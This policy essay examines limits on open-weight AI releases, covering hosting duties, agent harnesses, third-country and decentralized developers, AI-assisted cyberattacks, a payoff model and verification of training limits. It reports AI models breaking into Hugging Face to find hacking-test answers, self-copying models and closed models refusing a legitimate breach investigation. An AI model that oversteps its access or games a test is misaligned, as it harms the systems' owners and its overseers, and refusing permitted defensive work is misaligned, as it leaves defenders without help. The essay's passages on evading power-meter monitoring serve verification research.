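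Duties on hosts would apply after a model's release. In November 2026 six governments, including France and Canada, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Canadian prime minister's office published. They accepted that everyone in the AI industry is responsible according to their role. OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral also signed, but no Chinese company is listed. The declaration does not specify what each role involves, and hosts do several jobs. A site that distributes weights can remove a file but can't see what people do with it once they have downloaded it. A company that runs the model for its customers can record requests and close accounts. One that only rents out servers may know who is paying but not which model is running.

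These companies could reach many users, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted AI, were Chinese open-weight models. Some developers also have commercial reasons to keep in touch with hosts. Webster notes that Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of the revenue when other companies run their models, and the same contracts could require safety checks.

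A duty on server hosts is probably the most useful of these rules for dealing with self-copying. A copy of a large model needs a powerful server, which someone has to rent unless the model breaks into one. A host that verified its customers and could shut down suspicious machines might stop the copies from spreading, regardless of who had approved them. But the duty wouldn't cover anyone using their own hardware, including people who run small models at home. Customers with confidential data would also have reason to object to closer monitoring.

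That leaves the software around the model, which developers call a harness. A harness turns a model into an agent by passing the model's output to other programs and feeding back the results. Without one, a model can describe how to copy a file but can't copy it. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, thinks much of the danger comes from the harness. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face concludes that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including what an agent has permission to do and whether it works in an isolated environment. Harnesses also complicate testing before release, since someone may later build a better one than the testers used.

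Rules for agents could require such isolation. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, called for advanced models to be cut off from outside networks at first and for an international body to oversee containment standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. He has argued that the recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not point to a threat to human existence. If he is right, the case for rules on the people who set up and run agents is stronger, because better engineering would prevent many of the failures. The scientists addressed their request to organizations that develop or test models capable of cyberattacks. Inspectors can visit these organizations' offices, but regulators may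 not know about someone who connects a downloaded model to a homemade harness.

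## Who stays outside a US–China deal?

Rules on releasing models, hosting them and running agents need a government to enforce them, and an agreement between the US and China would commit only those two governments. It would not bind developers in third countries, groups that pool their computers to train models over the internet, or criminals who download models that others have trained.

How much this matters depends on what these outsiders can do without new American or Chinese models. They can use existing models cheaply, and stopping them is nearly impossible, but training a near-frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which few organizations have.

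| Activity | What it takes | What happens if American and Chinese developers stop publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Running a published model | A rented server, or a good gaming computer for a small model | Nothing changes for models already public |
| Adapting a published model | The same, plus data, skill and more computing power | It continues, but the starting models get older |
| Training a strong new model | Thousands of advanced chips and an expert staff | It continues wherever developers can get the chips |

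A model that others have adapted can be hard to assign to any one country. To investigate the July break-in, Hugging Face used a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that the American chipmaker Nvidia had compressed to run faster, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). If Beijing had banned new releases that week, Nvidia's version would still have been available.

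### Developers in third countries

The strongest open-weight model from a third country is probably Mistral Large 4. The French company Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centers. It has a trillion weights, a little over a third as many as Kimi K3. Mistral opened a preview to customers on October 6, 2026, and let security companies and state authorities test a version with fewer restrictions. It published the weights on October 29 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

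Results that Mistral chose to publish allow a rough guess at how far Mistral Large 4 lags behind the best closed models. On a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored 48 percent, about the same as GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber. If the two models are also about equal in cyber, Mistral Large 4 was eight or nine months behind when it came out. Graders who compared coding answers without knowing which model had written them preferred Claude Opus 5.5, the best closed model in the comparison, to Mistral Large 4 by 78 percent to 22.

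The hacking skills of Mistral's model matter more for an agreement. Mistral reports that the model scored 82 percent, the highest of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real software flaw and then repairing it. Several leading closed models score near zero because they refuse the task. Mistral advertises to network defenders that its model will do such work, but attackers can download the same weights. The model refuses almost 97 percent of plainly malicious cyber requests, although further training could weaken this safeguard. If Washington and Beijing set a limit on the hacking skill of released models, this model might well exceed it, and Mistral could still publish the next one.

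That would also change what a freeze on publishing achieves. If only American and Chinese developers stopped, publicly available capabilities would keep improving at whatever pace Mistral could manage. Mistral might fall further behind, because open developers learn from one another's models and papers, and most of the best ones would have stopped publishing. But two Chinese open models beat Mistral Large 4 by only five or six points on Artificial Analysis's cyber index, so on that measure losing Chinese releases would not set publicly available capabilities back very far.

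Mistral also has at least one European competitor working at the same scale. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes how the Italian company Domyn approached training a model with about a trillion weights on shared public computers. Engineers had thought this unfeasible because of how such machines are designed and connected. The method allows a company without its own large data center to attempt a model of this size, though it does not guarantee a good one.

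Programs elsewhere have been smaller or more dependent on Chinese work. K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 released in September 2025, was built on a 32-billion-weight model by China's Alibaba. South Korea began funding several companies in 2025 to train national models from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped one of them, Naver, partly because Naver had used Alibaba's weights for the part of its model that processes images. The Indian company Sarvam trained a 105-billion-weight model from scratch with government support, but that model is about a tenth the size of Mistral's.

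Developers in all these places rely heavily on Nvidia's chips. Although the Europeans have shown that they don't need a Chinese base model, they have not shown that they can build models without American hardware.

### Training over the internet

A second group of outsiders has no large data center. Developers normally train a big model on chips placed close together, because the chips have to combine their results after every step. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model with 671 billion weights by the ordinary method would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

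Decentralized developers get around the problem by exchanging results less often and sending much less data each time. The largest completed run so far appears to be Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a cycle that works roughly like this:

1. Every participant starts with the same weights, *w*, and trains on its own share of the text for 30 steps. Participant *r* ends up with slightly different weights, *w*ᵣ.
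2. Each participant calculates the change, Δᵣ = *w* − *w*ᵣ, and compresses it.
3. All participants download the selected changes and replace *w* with *w* − α × (the average of those changes), where α sets the size of the step.

For most of the run α was 1, so without compression the third step would just average the participants' weights. The compression keeps only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers and stores each in two bits, which makes the files about 146 times smaller. Participants save what they left out and add it to later rounds. Because they also exchange changes only once every 30 steps, they send about 4,400 times (30 × 146) less data than if they sent the full changes after every step.

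Anyone with suitable machines could join the run, including people who might cheat to collect the rewards. Blockchain-based software called Gauntlet therefore checks whether a sample of the contributions reduces the model's error. It gives a negative score to participants whose changes help more with random text than with their assigned text, since they may have copied someone else's work.

Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per weight per token, puts the computing power used at 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²), or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times as much as runs of this size. The gap shows in Covenant-72B's score of 67.1 percent on a standard test of general knowledge. That is only slightly better than the 65.6 percent of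 Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. According to the newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but would find it a little old-fashioned in 2026.

The roughly 20 participants each ran at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz estimates that renting eight of these chips costs about $50 an hour and concludes that almost no one can join.

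Other projects split the model itself across many machines, so that each needs to hold only part of it. Pluralis, a company working on this method, used it to train a model with 8.6 billion weights in a 40-day run that anyone could join. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 machines took part, mostly with consumer graphics cards. By the same rule of thumb, they did about a twentieth as much computing as Covenant's participants. No participant in such a system ever has the complete weights, and Pluralis is working on ways to stop anyone from extracting them. A non-release commitment is hard to apply here, since there may be no single developer that holds the weights and could publish them.

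Cruz's own company, Macrocosmos, used a similar method to train a model with 100 billion weights, more than Covenant-72B has. The run was a test of the system, and the company stopped it after two days to save money, when the model had processed only 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant's total. The chips were in five data centers in the United States, within reach of American law, so training a model on scattered machines does not by itself put its developers beyond a government's control.

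Epoch AI found that the computing power used in decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen before 2030 because the projects would struggle to get enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulates proteins. At its peak, it could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is about 40 times the size of Covenant's run and similar to the original GPT-4's, but far below the frontier of 2025.

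Bitcoin is the more worrying comparison. Its network uses about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same money could buy an AI data center big enough for a frontier training run. But people bought that equipment because they expected to earn bitcoins. A decentralized AI project would have to offer its participants something comparable, probably a share of the model's revenue, and nobody has shown that this works at that scale. The runs by Pluralis and Macrocosmos also used much less computing power than Covenant's, so growth may have slowed.

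For now, decentralized training adds nothing to what the public can do, because anyone can download a much better model from Moonshot or Mistral. It would matter more if those companies stopped releasing their models. Even then, groups training this way would need years to match the models people already have, although better training methods would shorten that time.

They have a better chance of adapting an existing model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Scattered machines can generate the attempts using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date, so slow connections are much less of a problem. The American company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model. If a deal ended new releases, groups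 like this could do the same with GLM-5.3, and monitoring of large training sites would probably miss them.

### Criminals and other users

Most people who misuse AI have no interest in training a model. Some use existing models to break into computer networks. In late November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organizations defend their networks, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model search for weaknesses and break in by itself. Security professionals had built these tools to test their clients' networks. The NCSC said attackers combined them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to models.

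As recently as September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. The tool the NCSC sees most often is Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

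Martin reports that the NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no ability a typical attacker would lack. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough. An AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agents are easy to detect at present because they generate so much activity, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

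This is evidence that the marginal risk from open models has so far come mainly from an increase in the number of attacks. An attacker who can try a thousand networks with the resources once needed for ten will find more victims, even with only old methods. The danger grows most for small, poorly defended organizations that attackers might not have bothered with before.

The NCSC names two sources of AI behind the rise, resold access to closed models and downloaded open models, but doesn't say how much each contributed, so its account doesn't support blaming the whole rise on open models. An agreement would affect the two differently. A closed developer can trace resold access and close the accounts, and both governments could prosecute the sellers. These measures don't work against someone running a downloaded model. Attackers can also switch sources if the other becomes cheaper or safer.

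The judgment "not novel" is also weak evidence about the next generation of tools. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. By December the agency had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organizations. If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by several months, criminals will have those abilities too.

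A US–China deal could keep stronger models out of criminals' hands only if no one else published them. Brookings expects people around the world to adopt the best models regardless of where they come from, unless trade barriers prevent it, and there is no reason to think criminals would choose differently.

### Could two governments impose a rule on everyone else?

One reply is that outsiders are less independent than they look. Most frontier training takes place in the United States and China. American companies design the chips that nearly everyone else wants, and Chinese companies publish many of the base models that smaller developers adapt. If the two governments agreed on a release threshold, Washington could allow chip sales only to those who followed it, and Beijing could cut off the supply of new base models.

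Chip controls would work best against a developer that wanted to reach the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest data centers, which Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 300,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. No one could build a site like that without Nvidia or one of its few rivals noticing the orders. Gulf states are especially exposed to these controls because they have needed American licenses to import the most advanced chips.

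A strong open model can be trained on a tiny share of the world's AI chips. Even if each of Mistral's 3,800 chips does the work of three H100s, the company used the equivalent of about 11,000 H100s. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the world's total in late 2025, which was equivalent to about 15.7 million. To stop a determined government from gathering that many chips, Washington would have to control almost every sale and resale. Controls would also come too late for the chips Mistral already has, which can train another model of the same size. Refusing to sell more would hurt mainly in later years, when competitors had moved to better hardware.

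Base models give Beijing even less leverage over developers in other countries. It can block new Chinese releases, but those developers can keep using Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and Mistral says it trained its own model from scratch.

The other objection is political, because many governments want AI sovereignty, meaning AI that they control and that no foreign government can switch off. Washington strengthened their case in June when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that the European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty. Nolan reports that Mistral pitches its new model to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told a panel that calls for sovereignty would probably lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models over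 American frontier ones, at least at the margin.

American officials have tried to win these countries over. The same Axios report describes an expansion of Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to build an American-led bloc for AI and chips. Thirty-five countries signed its declaration on AI. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". But Pax Silica aims to reduce reliance on Chinese technology, so it would be an awkward place for Washington to promote a rule it had written with Beijing. Some of its partners want both American technology and more independence. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, described his country's aim as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners", which suggests the country may be open to negotiation.

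Countries that want sovereignty over AI could still accept a common rule, because they can control a model without making it available to everyone. France could let Mistral build a model with dangerous hacking skills, keep the weights inside the country and share them only with its own agencies and vetted companies. That would give France most of the independence it wants without giving criminals a copy. Mistral has already shown that part of this system can work by letting state authorities test its latest model before publishing it.

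Threatening France's chip supply to enforce a bargain with China would be a poor way to start, because it would confirm what supporters of sovereignty say about dependence on Washington. Few third-country developers can train models on this scale, so the US and China would do better to bring those developers' home countries into the talks early and let them help set the threshold.

Countries that cannot train a strong model would be harder to persuade. For them, sovereignty depends on someone else publishing the weights, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever the developer's government decides. A ban on releasing the best models would leave them renting access from companies in the United States, China or perhaps France. They would want a guarantee that this access could not disappear in three days, as it did in June.

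## Does open release make a deal less attractive to each side?

The United States and China would themselves have to want limits on open-weight models before asking other countries to accept them. A joint non-release commitment would apply the same rule to both countries but restrict China much more, because most of its leading developers publish their best models.

### What Beijing would give up

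Publishing weights helps Chinese companies cope with American limits on their supply of advanced chips. A developer with a popular closed model has to serve customers with chips it also needs for training the next model. With an open model, users and hosting companies around the world can supply the chips. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, cites an estimate that four American companies invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. Another estimate puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion.

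Open release also puts pressure on American competitors. The 2025 essay *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI* describes openness as an old strategy for companies that are behind, because it helps them catch up and weakens the leader's position. Meta opened its Llama models for the same reason. Webster adds that cheap Chinese models challenge the high prices that American companies rely on.

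Open release can also bring China influence abroad. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping promised to promote Chinese open models abroad and train thousands of AI practitioners in developing countries. In Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng says people in many African countries use DeepSeek and a few other Chinese models far more than American ones. By March, Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Luong warns that the United States could lose its ability to set technical standards as a result.

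Beijing's leverage over foreign users comes from its next models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the export controls that China proposed in October as a signal that Beijing is letting the models flow out for now but could stop them. Beijing may well prefer to keep that choice, which a deal with Washington would turn into an obligation.

Beijing also has a reason to wait. Webster reports that several Chinese experts expect American developers, who are ahead, to run into any extraordinary danger first. Officials could then block the next Chinese release or require specific safeguards. This plan works only if officials recognize the warning and act on it. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has some of Mythos's hacking ability, four months after Anthropic's warning. Either Beijing did not consider that ability dangerous enough to stop the release,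 or it did not act in time.

### What Washington would give up

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorses open models, and much of the American AI industry wants that support to continue. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed, argues that open weights let small companies build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task or depending on one supplier. It warns that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposes banning open weights.

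American officials care most about staying ahead of China. During the May summit, Bessent called keeping the American lead "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A joint promise not to release open-weight models would help in one respect, by removing the cheapest competition to American closed models. Some American companies would welcome that more than others. In July, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

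Anthropic, one of those laboratories, denies wanting a ban. In a statement that month, it said its main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. That danger exists whether or not the government publishes its weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it keeps secret. A deal on open release would therefore not address one of Washington's biggest worries about China.

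Since China would give up more in the deal, Beijing would probably want something in return. The obvious request is access to chips, because their scarcity is part of why openness is so useful to Chinese companies. Anthropic wants to stop all sales of powerful chips to China because it considers chip supply the main constraint on Chinese models. An administration that puts the American lead first would also be reluctant to offer chips, but it could make smaller concessions. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports that Washington has threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and the administration could drop that threat. It could also guarantee Chinese users access to some closed American models, although Beijing might not want them to depend on that access.

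A deal would protect both governments from people neither of them controls, which was the aim Bessent gave for the talks in May. Webster thinks attacks on important Chinese systems, or a demonstration that AI had helped someone make a pathogen, could eventually persuade Beijing to restrict releases. A disaster traced to a Chinese model would also damage China's reputation, and he compares the likely recriminations to those over Covid. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to restrictions, because the government already monitors the Chinese internet closely.

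The size of this benefit is disputed. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the main obstacle for would-be weapon makers is a lack of practical expertise, laboratories and materials, which a model's text cannot supply. Anthropic is more worried about biology, where it thinks a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defense would take years to deploy. The two positions are closer than they seem. If materials and skill are the main obstacles today, a model that coached an amateur through laboratory work would make up for some of the missing skill, so the value of restraint should grow as models become more capable.

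### Will others release anyway?

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restraint can work at all. "What's the alternative?" he asked Hall. Once capable models are freely available, he argues, restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies, a reason to favor openness even if restraint did work. Stoica has a commercial interest here as a co-founder of Databricks, a data company that signed the industry letter. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes a similar argument by asking whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

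Stoica's objection is hard to answer if only the United States limits open release, because Moonshot and Z.ai would keep publishing and attackers would use their models. But a deal with China would cover those companies too. The objection would then depend on Mistral and the few other developers outside both countries who can train strong models, and they are months behind.

Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, accepts that protections are imperfect but compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. The comparison slightly overstates the value of restraint, because a thief who breaks into a cabinet gets one pistol, while everyone can use a model once a single copy is published. Restraint can provide delay, which is useful if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

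Developers can also use one another's releases to excuse their own. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy under which it will compare each model it considers releasing with the strongest open model available and with leading closed ones, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This comparison is sensible for a single company because it measures marginal risk. But if every developer reasons this way, each can publish a model slightly stronger than the last, and publicly available models can become much more capable without anyone taking a large step. Companies competing for users would find it hard to stop this by themselves, so the argument that others will release anyway is partly a reason for a joint rule.

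Loke and Casper go further in The Wire China and call open weights an "unusually promising" subject for cooperation. They argue that open models are easy to inspect and that the two governments share interests in them. Both governments want open models to flourish, and a serious incident could turn the public in both countries against such models. Users everywhere also benefit from an open model, which makes progress on it harder to count as a gain for one country and a loss for the other.

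Officials have also begun similar work separately. China's internet regulator urged open-model developers in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank close to the government tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI has examined DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper want the two governments to start soon, because rules each writes alone will become harder to reconcile.

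Loke and Casper are right that US and Chinese interests overlap, but the overlap is narrower than it looks. Each government wants the world to build on its own country's open models, and Loke and Casper acknowledge that either might be tempted to use safety standards to gain an advantage in that competition. The working group they propose would seek standards for high-risk models, which is a milder step than halting releases. Two governments that favor openness could accept a rule that leaves most models alone much more easily than a general promise to stop publishing.

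### A two-player example

A simple game shows how an outsider could spoil a deal that both sides want. Each government either holds back a dangerous model or lets its developers release it. The numbers are illustrative and only rank the outcomes.

| | China holds back | China releases |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3 for each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US releases** | US 2, China 0 | 1 for each |

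Both governments do best when neither releases, because that prevents the most misuse. If only one releases, it gains users and influence but still has to live with the misuse, so it gets 2. The other government also has to live with the misuse but gains no influence.

With these numbers, neither side gains by cheating on a partner that keeps its word, since holding back brings 3 and releasing brings 2. But a side that doubts its partner may release anyway, because releasing guarantees at least 1, whereas holding back could bring 0. If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* on average and releasing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore at least as good when *q* is one half or more.

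Now let a developer in a third country release a comparable model with probability *p*. Suppose that after this happens, restraint is worth 0 and releasing is worth 1, whatever the other government does. Even if each side fully trusts the other, restraint is the better choice only while

3(1 − *p*) ≥ 2(1 − *p*) + *p*,

which simplifies to *p* ≤ ½. At *p* = 0.2, restraint is worth 2.4 and releasing 1.8. At *p* = 0.6, restraint is worth 1.2 and releasing 1.4, so both governments would release, although both would still prefer a world in which nobody did.

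The outsider also makes mistrust more damaging. If the two uncertainties are independent, each side needs the probability that the other keeps its word, *q*, to be at least 1 / [2(1 − *p*)]. With no outsider, 50 percent is enough. If *p* is 0.4, each side needs to be about 83 percent sure, and if *p* is 0.5, it needs to be certain.

So the possibility of an outside release makes restraint pointless only if the release is fairly likely, and its probability, *p*, depends on what the deal covers. Mistral has already published a model about as good at coding as GLM-5.3, so for models of that strength *p* is close to 1 and a promise to hold back would achieve little. For a model well beyond today's best closed ones, *p* over the next six months is probably low.

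The result also depends heavily on the payoffs. Giving restraint a value of zero after an outside release is probably too pessimistic, because the outsider's model might be weaker or arrive later, and a government that has held back can change its mind. If restraint kept a value of 0.5 in that case, the limit on *p* would rise from one half to two thirds. A clause letting both sides publish once someone else had released an equally capable model would raise the limit further. It would make the deal easier to sign, but it would also let the least cautious developer anywhere decide when the deal ended.

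China's payoff for releasing alone may be higher than 2, because China could take over nearly the whole market for strong open models if American developers held back. Raising that payoff to 2.5 lowers China's limit on *p* to one third. If it were above 3, China would release even if no outsider existed, and the deal would need penalties or compensation to hold.

The game also assumes that the governments fully control their companies and choose only once. In reality, they would face the same choice with every new model and could answer a release with one of their own. The game keeps *p* fixed too, although the deal itself could change it. If the Americans and Chinese stopped publishing, Mistral would have the market for strong open models almost to itself and more reason to release. Bringing France into the agreement could have the opposite effect.

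### The Hugging Face investigation

The game also assigns a single value to joint restraint, which obscures the harm to defenders. The best evidence of that harm is what happened after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

The attack ran from July 9 to July 13, 2026. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says the models were looking for the answers to a hacking test. They took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, work out the order of the attack, find which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This work took hours, when it would usually take days.

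The staff first tried closed American models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", Forlini reports. The staff had to send them large amounts of real attack code, and the safeguards could not tell a company investigating a break-in from someone planning one. Running GLM-5.2 on their own machines avoided the refusals and kept the log's stolen credentials inside the company.

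People in both countries quickly drew political lessons from the case. Sacks wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, quoted experts who saw the case as proof of the value of open, shared AI. Both reactions make restraint harder to justify at home.

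Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, although a company whose business is distributing open models might have been expected to make that argument. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

The case is stronger evidence against clumsy safeguards on closed models than against a limit on future releases. A halt to new releases would have left GLM-5.2 available. Reading a log also takes much less hacking skill than building a new attack, so a rule that covered only the most dangerous models could still leave defenders with plenty of useful models. Closed developers could also fix part of the problem by approving companies like Hugging Face in advance. Some already give special access to researchers who work on defense, Hanna Foerster told Hall.

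However, approved access would not have kept the credentials inside the company. Some defenders will always need a model they can run themselves, and GLM-5.2 may no longer be good enough if attackers move on to stronger models. Developers could supply newer weights privately to hospitals, banks and security companies under contract, but each copy would add to the risk of theft.

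## Can a promise not to release weights be verified?

A government that withholds a valuable model will want to know that the other government is doing the same. In the two-player game, restraint made sense only for a side that was at least 50% confident its partner would also hold back, and the chance of a release by a third party raised the confidence required. Verification, or checking that the other party is keeping the agreement, would have to provide that confidence. Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns limits on training, and a promise not to release weights raises almost the opposite difficulties.

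A treaty could ban training any model with more than a set amount of computing power, or it could allow any training but ban publishing the weights of models above a certain level.

| | Training above the limit | Publishing above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| What a breach looks like | Chips at work in a building, much like chips doing permitted work | Files that anyone can download |
| Who can notice | Inspectors, insiders and intelligence agencies | Anyone |
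| How soon | Perhaps within a day at a monitored site, perhaps never at a hidden one | Usually within hours |
| Who is responsible | Whoever runs the site | Obvious if the developer announces it, often hard to prove if not |
| Whether anyone can undo it | Yes, by stopping the run or locking up the finished weights | No |

### Checking a limit on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on AI smarter than humans, has drafted a full agreement for the United States and China to lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and have inspectors monitor those above 10²². The threshold for the ban is low, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody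 could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcing such a limit into three jobs: making sure known chips do only permitted work, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips.

At a known site, inspectors can begin by counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in. The operator would then account for the chips' time. A site with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 700,000 of them, 20,000 remain. An H100 manages roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the missing hours would allow

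20,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 × 10²² operations.

That site could not have broken the 10²⁴ limit by itself, but 35 like it could have done so together.

To confirm the declared work, inspectors could rerun a sample of it in a data center that both governments trust and compare the results. They could also record or restrict the data that passes between chips. Scher and Thiergart think restriction is especially promising. For example, each chip could exchange data quickly within a group of 128 but only slowly with the rest of the site. Answering users' questions sends little data out of a group, while a large training run has to move enormous updates between groups.

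A meter on the power supply would be less intrusive. During an ordinary large training run, the chips calculate, which uses a lot of power, and then exchange results, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that searches for this rhythm and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. When the operator did nothing to hide a run, the software detected it at least 96 percent of the time from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

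They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. Only one worked well, which was to vary the amount of work in each cycle widely, and its strongest version hid the rhythm in 73 percent of the five-minute periods. But training a large model takes weeks, so the software can combine weak evidence from many periods. For each period, it calculates *p*, the share of periods without a large training run that look at least as suspicious. It multiplies the values of 1/(2√*p*) for all periods so far and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A period with *p* = 0.5 multiplies the product by about 0.7, and one with *p* = 0.001 multiplies it by about 16. If the site is not running a large training run, the chance that it ever triggers an alarm is at most about one in a thousand.

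This method caught 87 percent of the disguised runs within a day, but most of the others would have escaped no matter how long the meter ran. In a small real training run, the strongest disguise required 93 percent more computing power to reach the same result. The power readings all came from simulations, so nobody knows yet how well the method works at a real data center. Kimpson and colleagues also note that some permitted work has the same rhythm the software detects.

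Tracking new chips looks easier because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that three companies make the fast memory the chips need. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips unrealistic for now.

Hidden chips are the weakest point. Researchers at Epoch AI have traced more than three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably pick out sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, because few other buildings of that size need such large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.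 Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government concealed it. Some researchers have considered the seabed as a hiding place, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether building there on the necessary scale is feasible. The satellite estimate rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

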